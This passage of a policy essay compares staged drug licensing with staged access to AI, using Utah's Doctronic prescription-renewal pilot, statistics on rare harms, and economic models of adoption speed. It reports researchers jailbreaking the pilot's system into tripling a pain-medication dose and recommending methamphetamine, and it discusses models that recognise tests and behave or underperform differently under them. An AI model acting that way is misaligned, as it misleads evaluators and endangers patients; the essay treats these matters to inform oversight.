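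The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' existing records, and noted that ordinary prescription renewals often get little individual review. This is a fair point, but it changes the test for wider access from whether the system is safe to whether it is as safe as current practice. To apply that test, the state would have to measure current practice as carefully as it measures the system.

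Later figures show that the evidence accumulated slowly. Nonalgorithmic, citing an October investigation by the radio station KUER, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. If only completed renewals count towards the 250, at most two of the nine classes could have reached it. Two doctors had disagreed with the system on safety grounds in 13 cases. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, the doctors disagreed with the system on more than 2% of them. Doctronic reported no adverse events.

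The threshold is the weakest part of the gate, because the agreement lists measures, such as how often the system agrees with doctors, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) says only that the third phase can begin if the system is "deemed safe" in the first two. The state's written policy is now firmer. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the office and the relevant regulator must approve a pilot's benchmarks before anyone signs an agreement, and that the office publishes them.

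The state has also brought in ten volunteer clinicians to check the Doctronic data, according to Nonalgorithmic. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state was adding pilots in areas such as acne care.

Reviewers in the third phase would find common errors but could easily miss rare ones. If the system renewed 10,000 prescriptions in a month and made ten serious mistakes, a random 5% sample would include none of them about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample would include none about 35% of the time. Reviewers could catch more serious mistakes by choosing the riskiest drugs and patients instead of sampling at random.

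### When early users are unlike later ones

The rule of three applies to later users only if they resemble the earlier ones. Utah's first users had to pass an online identity check, photograph a label and describe their own symptoms. The list includes two drugs for Alzheimer's disease, and many people who take them would struggle to do this. If the system makes most of its mistakes with patients who can't describe their condition well, hardly any of those mistakes may show up among the first few hundred users.

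Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues warn that real questions often differ dramatically from those in test sets, and that users adapt their requests as they gain experience. Someone who starts by asking a chatbot what a word on a lab report means may, six months later, ask it whether to stop taking a drug.

The calculation also assumes that uses are independent of one another. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients came back almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. If 100 patients account for 250 renewals, the renewals for each patient involve overlapping circumstances, so together they provide less evidence than renewals for 250 different patients would.

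Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If uses come in groups of size m, and results within a group have a correlation of r, n uses carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent ones. For example, 3,000 clean uses from 30 clinics, with 100 uses each and a correlation of 0.1, would be worth about 275 independent uses. The upper limit on the harm rate would then be about 1.1% rather than 0.1%.

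No correction of this kind can account for a fault that has not yet been triggered. If regulators discovered a dangerous interaction between two common drugs and nobody updated the system, then even after millions of safe renewals it could wrongly approve the combination for hundreds of patients in a day. Regulators therefore have to look for shared points of failure and test them directly.

### Why vetted users say little about misuse

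Misuse is even harder to estimate from a clean record, because the people responsible are trying to cause it. The chance that a randomly chosen user successfully misuses a model is roughly m × s, where m is the share of users who are malicious and s is the share of those who succeed. Vetting reduces m, but general release will raise it, so a regulator considering general release needs to know s, which depends on the strength of the safeguards.

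The table uses invented figures to compare a vetted stage with a public one. It covers strong safeguards, which one in 1,000 malicious users gets past, and weak ones, which half of malicious users get past.

| | Vetted stage | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 15,000 | 10 million |
| Malicious share (m) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected malicious users | 0.15 | 10,000 |
| Successful misusers with strong safeguards | 0.00015 | 10 |
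| Successful misusers with weak safeguards | 0.075 | 5,000 |

The vetted stage would have a 93% chance of ending without any successful misuse even with the weak safeguards, and would almost certainly end that way with the strong ones. We therefore can't tell from a clean record whether the safeguards would let through 10 malicious members of the public or 5,000. Extending the vetted stage would hardly help, since almost nobody in it is attacking the safeguards.

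The percentage of attempts blocked can also mislead. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, a developer might report that the safeguards stop 99% of attacks. But a person who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and anyone who succeeds can tell others how. The threshold should therefore be based on what a determined person can achieve over days or weeks.

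### Red-teaming and capability evaluations

Red-teaming is the direct way to learn about s. Every tester acts as a malicious user, so a few dozen skilled testers can provide more information about the safeguards than thousands of honest customers.

Utah has evidence from both ordinary use and deliberate attacks. About three months into its pilot of an AI prescription refill tool, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But security researchers had already announced that they had tricked the system behind the tool into spreading vaccine conspiracy theories, tripling a patient's dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026).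 The state replied that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely and that hard stops prevent the release of controlled drugs. These findings are compatible because ordinary patients refilling blood pressure pills don't try to manipulate the system.

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows only that these testers didn't find one in the time they had. A gate should therefore specify the testers' skill, hours and access to the system. Testers who know how the safeguards work, or who can try the model with the safeguards off, will find more in a week than an outsider with an ordinary account.

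Capability evaluations test what a model could do if its safeguards failed. Testers might ask it to break into a copy of a company's network, or compare how far beginners get with a laboratory task with and without its help. If the model adds nothing to what people can already do with a search engine, a jailbreak matters much less, and that result can justify wide access even when nobody trusts the classifiers. If the model adds a lot, the case for release has to depend on the safeguards and on who the users are.

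Tests for dangerous capabilities can underestimate a model. A tester may give it poor instructions or too few tools, and someone else may get much better results a month after release. Testers can guard against this by training the model further on the dangerous task before measuring its ability. They can also leave a safety margin below the level of ability that would cause concern.

### Models that behave differently under test

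A drug molecule acts the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, but an AI model's behaviour depends on the text it receives, and a test may look different from real use. Developers train models on text that includes descriptions of AI safety tests, so a model can behave well when a request resembles a test and badly when it doesn't. It can also underperform on a test of dangerous abilities. Regulators exposed a similar problem in 2015, when they found that Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model could acquire such a habit in training without its developer intending it.

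In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave several models records of AI conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Given one record of each kind, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. This ability removes one reason to assume that good behaviour under test will continue after release, though a model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it.

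In silent deployment, a system handles genuine cases but nobody acts on its answers. This partly addresses the problem of systems detecting that they are being tested, because genuine cases give fewer clues. Xu and colleagues would use this stage to record how often the system disagrees with clinicians and which of its safeguards are triggered. The method works well for a tool that reads scans, but not for an agent that sends emails or runs programs, because each step depends on what the last one did. Testers can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in monitored use. A large difference would be a good reason to delay wider access until someone can explain it.

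### Surrogate endpoints and benchmarks

Accelerated approval has a similar weakness to AI testing, because a surrogate endpoint such as tumour shrinkage can point the wrong way.

The best-known warning about surrogates comes from heart medicine. People who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed. In 1989 its investigators reported that 56 of 730 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on the placebo. The drugs improved the surrogate, irregular heartbeats, but caused deaths in another way. Doctors still prescribe flecainide to other patients, and it is on Utah's list.

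Benchmarks, standard sets of test questions with known answers, have the same role for AI models. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues compare medical benchmarks to multiple-choice exams. They are cheap to run and show whether a model has basic knowledge, but they leave out much of the complexity of real care. A patient may not mention the symptom that matters, or may not understand a correct answer. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues consider benchmarks a necessary starting point but not enough to validate performance in the real world.

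Benchmarks are also easier to game than most surrogate endpoints. A developer can train a model until it does well on a particular test, but a drug company can't make a tumour shrink only when it is scanned. Test questions can also end up in a model's training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization.

Before relying on a surrogate, drug researchers look for evidence from several trials that treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also had a larger effect on the outcome. A correlation between the surrogate and the outcome is not enough. An AI regulator could similarly check whether past models that scored higher on a safety benchmark caused fewer incidents per million uses after release. Until someone has done that for a benchmark, a high score is a poor reason to end a monitored stage, though it is a reason to begin one.

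How relevant the tested task is to the permitted use also matters. Doctronic's proposal to Utah cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, although the leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Urgent care mostly deals with new problems, whereas renewing a drug that someone has taken for years depends more on noticing what has changed.

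### The dispute over the first gate

Drug researchers have already argued about how much evidence an early licence should require. In the BMJ article *"Adaptive pathways" to drug authorisation*, Davis and colleagues (2016) objected that the European plan lowered the standard of evidence. They did not believe that data from everyday practice could make up for missing trials, and pointed out that companies often fail to complete promised studies. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses whether new drugs are better than existing ones, similarly objected after the EMA's pilot that the EMA had still not explained how real-world data could fill the gap.

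Advocates replied that only the accepted uncertainty changes, not the required balance of benefit and risk. Both sides have a point. In a simple example, two drugs each appear to save ten lives for every 1,000 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the first drug runs from 5 to 15 lives saved. For the second, which was tested in smaller trials, it runs from 10 lives lost to 30 saved. The best estimate is the same for both drugs, so the required balance is too. But judging from the trials alone, the second drug has about a one in six chance of doing more harm than good, while the first has a negligible chance.

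A regulator that licensed 60 drugs like the second would expect about ten of them to be harmful, but the group as a whole would save lives. This policy is reasonable if later evidence identifies the harmful ones and the regulator acts on it. Otherwise, patients will keep taking them. The case for a permissive first gate therefore depends largely on whether the later gates work.

The critics are right that a large volume of everyday data doesn't solve the problem. If doctors mostly give a new drug to fitter patients, 10% of whom die within a year, and the old drug to frailer patients, 20% of whom die, the new drug will seem to halve the death rate even if it does nothing. Three million records will give the same wrong answer as 3,000, only with a narrower margin of error. Researchers can adjust for differences they have recorded, such as age, but not for those they haven't.

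Records of AI use have the same defect, since people choose which tools to use and for what. But the developer of a hosted model can often assign thousands of users at random to the old or new version within hours, which a drug company can't do after approval. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, though it requires users' consent where the stakes are high. The developer still sees only what happens inside its service, so it can count how many users come back but not how many took the wrong dose of a medicine.

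The advocates' reasoning also works less well for the most dangerous models. Averaging over 60 drugs makes sense because each can harm only so many people before someone notices. If one model in 60 could help someone start an epidemic, the benefits of the other 59 might never make up for it, and the next gate would come too late. A regulator can accept uncertainty about whether a model is useful, or about mistakes it can find and correct, but it should demand much stronger evidence about irreversible harms.

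### Evidence of benefit

Most AI testing before release checks for danger and leaves buyers to judge whether the product is any good. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is critical of the industry, argued in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that regulators should also require evidence of benefit. Every drug carries some risk, and the FDA can't judge whether that risk is acceptable until it knows how the drug helps patients. Likewise, a hospital AI tool that misses one diagnosis in 500 could reasonably be banned or widely adopted, depending on what doctors miss without it.

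Requiring proof of benefit for every use would be excessive. Someone who drafts emails with a model can see whether the drafts are good, and loses little if they aren't. The case for requiring proof is stronger when users can't judge the result themselves, as with medical advice, or when other people bear the risk, as with a model that writes exploits. The requirement is also easier to meet when the permission names a use. A developer can show that security teams fix serious flaws sooner with the model, but it can't show that a general-purpose model "works".

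Utah's AI office reported after three months that it had no robust evidence of benefits, because most of the relevant measures were planned for later phases. It had only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages. The measures in the agreement include patient satisfaction and the time from request to pharmacy, but these are surrogates too, because a patient may be happy with the quick renewal of a drug they should have stopped taking.

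A better measure would be whether the service helps patients stay on their medicines, which is Doctronic's own argument for it. Pavelle says that failure to take medicines accounts for 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from obstacles to getting a prescription. The state could offer the service to a random half of the patients whose prescriptions are about to run out, then compare how many days patients in each half go without their medicine and how many end up in hospital.

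## How fast to widen access when AI spreads quickly

Staged permission protects people only if someone finds a harm before it reaches most of them. The safe pace therefore depends on how fast use grows compared with how fast harms are found.

Suppose an AI service has 100,000 users, doubles every month, and has a fault that takes six months to detect. By then it has 100,000 × 2^6 users, or 6.4 million. If access were capped at the starting level, it would still have 100,000. If the fault harms one user in 1,000, it harms 6,400 people without the cap and 100 with it.

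The exponent is the number of doublings during the delay. Exposure would be 800,000 if detection took three months instead of six, or if the number of users doubled every two months instead of every month. If detection takes six months and the developer and the regulator take another two to agree on what the evidence means, exposure reaches 25.6 million.

A cap does less to limit harms that are rare but appear immediately. Suppose one user in 10,000 is harmed each month, and a regulator needs 30 cases to notice. A service capped at 100,000 users produces ten cases a month, so the regulator notices after three months. A service that starts at 100,000 users and doubles monthly produces ten cases in the first month and 20 in the second, so the regulator notices after two. Either way, 30 people are harmed before the regulator notices. Economists who disagree about how fast to adopt AI largely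 disagree about whether harms become detectable as time passes or as more people use the system.

### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, spread faster than anyone acted on the evidence about its risks. The FDA approved it in May 1999. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after a trial found about twice as many cardiovascular problems as with a placebo, with the excess confined to people who had taken it for 18 months or more. According to Merck figures reported by NPR (2004), 2 million people were taking the drug at that point and more than 84 million had used it at some time.

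A warning had come much earlier, in March 2000, when Merck finished a trial called VIGOR. Heart attacks in the trial were five times as common on rofecoxib as on naproxen, an older painkiller. The FDA received the findings that June but did not change the drug's label until April 2002, according to a statement at a Senate Finance Committee hearing. Merck attributed the difference in heart attacks to naproxen protecting the patients who took it.

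David Graham, an FDA drug safety official, told the same hearing that the new label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham (2004) estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden deaths in the United States. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that his superior at the FDA disputed the figures. Graham also noted that the FDA had extended the approval to children with rheumatoid arthritis in August 2004, about six weeks before the withdrawal.

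If people had started on rofecoxib at a steady rate, about four in five would have started after the FDA received the VIGOR results, while experts argued about the signal in them. An adaptive licence could have required Merck to settle the question about naproxen before the drug reached more patients.

Regulators could also have had firmer evidence sooner. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) searched the records of British general practitioners and repeated their analysis, adding a year of data each time. One method compared patients' use of rofecoxib just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with their own earlier use, and showed a clear link within two years of launch. A second method, which compared these patients with similar ones who had no such event, took three years. *Can Electronic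 Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports a strong signal in European records by the third quarter of 2000, more than three years before use there peaked.

These researchers knew which drug and which harm to look for. A regulator watching hundreds of drugs for every kind of harm would have had many false alarms. But the usual alternative, waiting for doctors to report suspected side effects, works badly for a harm as common as heart attacks.

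### How fast AI models reach people

Rofecoxib took more than five years to reach its 84 million users. ChatGPT had 100 million two months after launch (Gans, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, 2024). It had 900 million weekly users in February 2026 (DoNews, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*) and more than a billion active users by the end of July (AFP, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). On 2 November, an OpenAI executive put weekly users at 1.2 billion, up 200 million in two months (IT之家, *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据*, 2026). Depending on the period measured, ChatGPT's users now double about every eight to twenty months, much more slowly than in the example above.

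A developer with an established service can move its existing users to a new model all at once, so the model can go from a test group to hundreds of millions of people without gradual growth in between. OpenAI's sycophantic update reached ChatGPT's general users within about a day. A cap on access therefore has to apply to each version of a model rather than to the service.

A regulator could also set separate limits for the number of people who use a model and the number of organisations that have handed a whole task over to it, because the two can grow at different speeds. Bad medical advice can spread as fast as people open accounts, whereas a fault in an automated drug-ordering system spreads only as fast as hospitals install it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes two views of how AI will spread. On one, regulation, liability, infrastructure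 and the difficulty of reorganising a workplace will slow adoption however capable the models are. On the other, sufficiently capable systems will help to solve these problems. So far people have taken up AI at unprecedented speed, but organisations have been slower to build it deeply into their work.

Developers also release new models faster than slow harms appear. Anthropic released successive Mythos models two months and then five months apart. At that pace, a developer would replace a model three to nine times before a harm with rofecoxib's 18-month delay became visible.

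This makes a cautious schedule hard to apply. If a regulator let a model's users grow tenfold every six months, starting from 100,000, the model would need two years to reach a billion people, and its developer would have retired it long before then. Some people have proposed a minimum wait between models for related reasons. Another option is to study slow harms separately from any one version. Researchers could follow the same users for years as the models change, and compare them with people who use chatbots little or not at all. Such a study could detect a growing dependence on chatbots, though it might not identify which version caused it.

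### When rivals catch up

A developer's cap covers only its own model. Two graduates published their own full-sized GPT-2 six months after OpenAI announced the model. Nine weeks after Mythos Preview, Anthropic itself released a public model of the same class, though with safeguards. Open-weight models have tended to trail the best closed ones by a few months to about a year, depending on the task and how the gap is measured.

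The catch-up time limits what a single developer can achieve by waiting. Suppose the developer of the service with the six-month detection delay keeps to 100,000 users. In month three, a rival opens an equally dangerous model to 100,000 people, and its users double monthly, reaching 800,000 by month six. The first developer's cap has still prevented most of the 6.4 million exposures, but it prevents fewer if the people it turned away rush to the rival.

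How much this matters depends on the harm. Sycophancy was a fault in one version of one product. A rival's model will have its own faults, so a cap on the first model still protects the people who would have used it. The ability to write exploits is different, because an attacker needs only one model that has it. The least careful developer then decides when attackers get access, and if that developer publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw them.

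The usual reply is that even a few months let defenders prepare. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, note that slow growth allows time to write laws and develop technical protections, as well as time to learn. When they add this to their model, a harmful technology can become safe over time, but is less likely to once it has reached a large scale.

Project Glasswing partly supports this reply, since its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws before a public model of the same class appeared. But repairs were slower than discoveries. If defenders could repair 2,000 flaws a month (an invented figure), a three-month lead would leave 4,000 of the 10,000 open. Attackers can also study published repairs to find flaws in systems whose owners haven't installed the repairs. Paying more people to write and install repairs might therefore do more good than another month of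 restricted access.

### Learning by waiting or by use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the best-known economic case for going slowly. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors won't be able to switch back, and the damage grows as the technology improves. Society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely, however few sectors have adopted the technology.

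In this model a sector should switch once

yearly gain > μ × λ × η × loss

where μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, and η is the chance of being unable to switch back. The loss includes all future damage, discounted to its present value. Over time μ falls and the gain rises, so sectors adopt one after another, the least dangerous first. Adoption is slow at the start and then speeds up.

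Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate their model with μ at 20%, λ at 5% and η at 50%. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. The more promising technology should spread more slowly because its damage would also grow faster, and because a short delay matters little when future benefits are so large. This holds only when the potential damage exceeds the benefit.

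The specific numbers deserve little weight. With λ at 5%, an uneventful year lowers μ only from 20% to 19.2%, so almost any sensible policy will look slow. Discounting also has a large effect. At the paper's discount rate of 4%, permanent damage that starts at $1 a year has a present value of about $71 if it grows by 2.6% a year, but $500 if it grows by 3.8%. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions, and say that early adoption in a few sectors might help people learn.

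Gans's model has two periods, and people discover whether AI is harmful only by using it. The more they adopt in the first period, the more likely they are to find any harm before the second. This favours fast adoption if they can reverse it. They may even benefit from adopting a technology that they expect to do more harm than good at first, because they will drop it if it proves harmful and keep it if it doesn't.

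A simple two-period example shows how much the results depend on the assumptions. A technology is equally likely to benefit society by 1 in each period or harm it by 1 in each period, so its expected value is zero. Partial adoption reduces both the possible benefit and the possible harm. Either full adoption or one period of laboratory work would reveal whether the technology is beneficial or harmful. The table gives the best policy for the first period and the expected gain over both periods.

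| How people learn | If they can undo adoption | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt fully at once: gain 0.5 | Adopt halfway, then expand if no harm appears: gain 0.125 |
| By studying it in the laboratory | The pace makes no difference: gain 0.5 | Wait for the result: gain 0.5 |

Full adoption gains nothing on average in the first period, but it reveals whether the technology is harmful. In the second period, people therefore gain 1 in half of cases and stop using the technology in the other half. If they couldn't stop, the information would be useless to them. Halfway adoption is then a compromise, because it finds only half of the harmful technologies but leaves people less committed to them. If laboratory work can show whether a technology is harmful, there is no reason to take that risk.

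Acemoglu and Lensman therefore differ from Gans mainly on where the evidence comes from. Gans also finds that when adoption is irreversible, people inclined to adopt at once should often hold back. Those inclined to stay out may want a limited trial, which is close to a narrow first licence. Gans (2024) makes the practical version of this argument in an opinion piece, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, which favours more small-scale experiments over a pause in development, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage.

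AI harms belong in different cells of the table. A developer can learn how often a chatbot misreads lab results by letting people use it, and can correct the fault within days, so it has good reason to expand access quickly. Dependence on a chatbot takes time to appear, and adding users in the first month won't reveal it any sooner. The harm from helping someone build a biological weapon is irreversible, and nobody should try to learn about it through public use. Red-teaming and capability tests are the equivalent of laboratory work for that risk. They take weeks or months, not the decades in Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, so their argument for waiting doesn't imply a 40-year wait.

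### Caps and speed limits

In practice, the developer usually knows more than the regulator, which both models leave out. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, ask what a regulator should do when it can't tell what a developer will learn, or how quickly, if at all. They assume that the developer wants to go further than the regulator would on the same evidence, and that progress is irreversible. They look for the rule that does best in the worst case.

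The proposed policy resembles a regulatory sandbox. The developer may pay a fixed fee to enter, and can then expand freely up to a hard cap. Below the cap there is no extra tax on each step, so the developer responds fully to what it learns. Any news bad enough to make even the developer stop would also make the regulator want to stop. The developer cannot expand past the cap, however optimistic it is privately.

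The cap guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose the next expansion would bring a benefit of 10 if all goes well, while a disaster would cost society 100, of which the developer would bear 20. The developer will expand if it thinks the chance of disaster is below 33%, but society should want it to expand only if the chance is below about 9%. If nothing goes wrong for a year and the developer's estimate falls from 40% to 25%, it will expand, sincerely believing that the evidence has improved. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that taxes without a cap can allow extremely bad outcomes of this kind.

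When the regulator is also learning, it should adjust the cap, but only as its own beliefs change. This condition is demanding by the standards of 2026, because Anthropic decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough for general release, and the cap is supposed to guard against a developer's own confidence.

Their 2026 paper accounts for the passage of time and derives a speed limit, a cap on how far the technology can expand in each period. The limit rises faster or slower as evidence comes in, and a developer may go more slowly if it has private doubts. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the best worst-case guarantee and that, among the rules that do, it is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. If the regulator did have reason to abandon it, a developer may press ahead or hold back to influence the next rule. They don't say how high the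 limit should be or who should set it.

A limit on how fast access grows suits staged permission better than a fixed cap, because adding users reveals rare, immediate harms and the time between increases lets slow ones appear. The regulator still has to guess how long the slow harms take to appear. Even if a harm doesn't occur among 100,000 users, by the rule of three it could still affect one person in 33,000, or about 36,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users.

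Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, ask how strict the first approval should be if a regulator can withdraw the product later. In their model, a company pays for research before approval. After approval, evidence keeps arriving at no direct cost, but a bad product does damage for as long as it stays on the market. Under the ideal policy, the company abandons the product if confidence in it falls to one threshold during research, introduces it if confidence reaches a second, and withdraws it if confidence later drops below a third, which is no higher than the second.

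A company left alone would introduce the product immediately and never withdraw it, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad. Henry and colleagues compare three remedies: control over approval, compulsory withdrawal, and liability for damage. The best mix depends on how much a good product benefits people other than its maker. If those benefits are small, the regulator should set approval and withdrawal at their ideal levels and use liability to discourage excessive experimentation. If they are large, as with a COVID-19 vaccine during the pandemic, the regulator should approve earlier, be slower to withdraw, and shield the company from liability so that the company has enough reason to do the research.

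Henry and colleagues contrast drugs, which take an average of 12 years from preclinical testing to FDA approval, with aircraft, where liability plays a larger part. American regulators authorised the Boeing 737 MAX after less than two years of tests. The threat of lawsuits was not enough to prevent two crashes, which killed 346 people before authorities around the world grounded the aircraft.

For AI, this model supports earlier release of tools whose harms build up gradually and stop when the developer withdraws them, such as a medical chatbot with a slightly raised error rate, but not of a model that could help start an epidemic. Large public benefits would also justify a lenient first gate, but regulators can check a developer's claim of such benefits more easily for a vaccine than for a general-purpose model.

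### The cost of delay

Delaying access can also harm people. Patients can miss their treatment window while a drug awaits its licence, and delays in access to AI can cause similar harm. A model that catches diagnoses doctors miss may reach a hospital only after a patient's cancer has spread. A security team can't use a better model to prevent an attack that happens before the team receives it.

Suppose a medical model would save 1,000 lives a month in general use, but may have a hidden fault that would kill 50,000 people before anyone found it. Six months of tests would reveal the fault, but holding the model back for that long would mean 6,000 deaths it could have prevented. The delay saves lives on balance only if the chance of a fault is above 12%. If the tenth of users with the greatest need get the model at once, and they account for half the benefit, the delay for everyone else means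 only 3,000 such deaths. The fault could still kill 5,000 early users, but the tests would prevent the other 45,000 deaths. Staging therefore saves more lives than immediate release to everyone if the chance of a fault is above about 7%.

How much people lose by waiting also depends on what they can use in the meantime. Most patients who took rofecoxib could have taken naproxen or another painkiller. They would have lost little from a slower launch, and people at high risk of stomach bleeding, for whom the older drugs were most dangerous, could have received it first. AI users can usually still use the previous model. When Anthropic blocked biology questions on Fable 5, an older model answered them. By waiting, users lose the difference between the two models, which may be small for someone drafting emails but large for a hospital under attack from people with a better model. Some users will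 also respond to a restriction by switching to a rival with weaker safeguards, and then the delay may not make them safer.

Acemoglu and Lensman can treat short delays as minor losses because they add up output over the whole future. But someone who dies this year gets none of that later output, and a regulator that adopted their reasoning would have to defend it to that person's family. Regulators hear more from people a product has harmed than from people who would have benefited from it, most of whom never find out. Developers have the opposite bias because they lose sales every month that access is restricted. A regulator could make both biases easier to spot by publishing, before each stage begins, its estimate of who would lose from a month's delay and how much.

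## Duties after release, and narrowing or withdrawing permission

Some harms will come to light only after many people are using a product, however carefully the regulator sets the pace. The maker of a product with an early licence must therefore report harms, finish the studies it promised, and accept a narrower licence, or none, if the evidence turns out badly.

### What a drug maker owes

A company that sells a drug in the United States has 15 days to tell the FDA about any adverse event that is both serious and unexpected, wherever in the world it happened. Less urgent cases go into periodic reports, due every quarter for the first three years and once a year after that. The federal rule, eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, covers any adverse event associated with a drug, whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it, so a company must report a heart attack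 even if the patient was old and smoked.

When a new danger emerges, the maker has to change the drug's label. In the worst cases it must add a boxed warning, the most prominent kind. Until 2007 the FDA had to negotiate label changes, and rofecoxib's took almost two years. The FDA can now order them.

Safety problems are often discovered after a drug is approved. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) later had at least one safety event, meaning a new boxed warning, an FDA safety alert, or, in only three cases, withdrawal for safety reasons. For half of the 71, the first event came more than four years after approval. Drugs with accelerated approval had more events.

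*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports a higher figure for cancer drugs, 36 of 52 (69%), but that figure includes ordinary new label warnings. Six of the 52 drugs got a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons. Nine of the 36 later received accelerated approval for further indications, so a regulator can widen a drug's licence even as it adds warnings.

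### How often the promised studies arrive

Follow-up studies have a patchier record. Moore and Furberg (2014), in *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, looked at 20 drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The agency had required 85 follow-up studies for 19 of them, according to Healio (2013). Five years later, the makers had fulfilled 26 of these commitments (31%) and submitted eight more for review. By then, five of the drugs had received a new or expanded boxed warning.

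Steven Woloshin and colleagues checked 614 studies that the FDA required in 2009 and 2010. According to The Rheumatologist, they found that 20% had never started and 9% were running late. The FDA replied that 88% of all its required studies were on their original schedule in 2015. Both accounts could be right, because the FDA counted studies from every year, and a study with a distant deadline can be on schedule before it begins.

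The latest figures are better. Al-Faruque (2026) describes an analysis of drugs approved from 2016 to 2023. Companies had completed 76 of 88 required trials (86%) by the end of 2023. This count covers only clinical trials of safety or efficacy, for 59 drugs, so it doesn't prove that companies have become almost three times as reliable since 2008.

Confirmatory studies matter most, since without them nobody knows whether an early licence was a good idea. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) traced every accelerated approval for cancer up to 2022. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) covered riskier drugs, those approved on the basis of trials with no comparison group.

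| Early approvals for cancer | Total | Converted to full approval | Withdrawn | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, all, 1992–2022 (Tibau and colleagues) | 166 | 102 (61%) | 30 (18%) | 34 (20%) |
| United States, no comparison group, to August 2025 (Du and colleagues) | 161 | 71 (44%) | 23 (14%) | 67 (42%) |
| China, no comparison group, to August 2025 (Du and colleagues) | 105 | 25 (24%) | 2 (2%) | 78 (74%) |

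Of the 67 unresolved American approvals, 18 were overdue. China's scheme is much younger, which explains some of its backlog.

Full approval doesn't always mean a drug helps people live longer. Only 34 of the 102 converted approvals in Tibau and colleagues' study had a confirmatory trial that showed longer survival. Those 34 took a median of 2.2 years to convert, compared with 3.7 years for the rest. One plausible reason is that a company with an excellent drug wants to prove it quickly, while a company with a mediocre one can keep earning money until the drug's benefit is settled. Tibau and colleagues think doctors and patients should treat a late study as a warning sign.

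Approving drugs on uncertain evidence puts some patients at risk. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 178,708 people on Medicare took cancer drugs during a period of accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. About 30,000 of them (17%) took a drug for an indication later removed from the label. Early access still gained patients some 76,000 years of life, but three approvals accounted for 68% of that gain.

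### Narrowing and withdrawing a licence

In September 2022 the US health department's inspector general reported that more than a third of drugs with accelerated approval had unfinished confirmatory trials. Of those drugs, 34% had at least one trial past its planned completion date, according to the law firm Cooley (2023). Congress changed the law that December. The new version of *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, a section of the U.S. Code, lets the FDA require that a confirmatory study be under way before approval. It also makes the agency set the study's conditions by the day it approves the drug. These may include how many patients to enrol and when to finish. Another section requires a progress report at least every 180 days.

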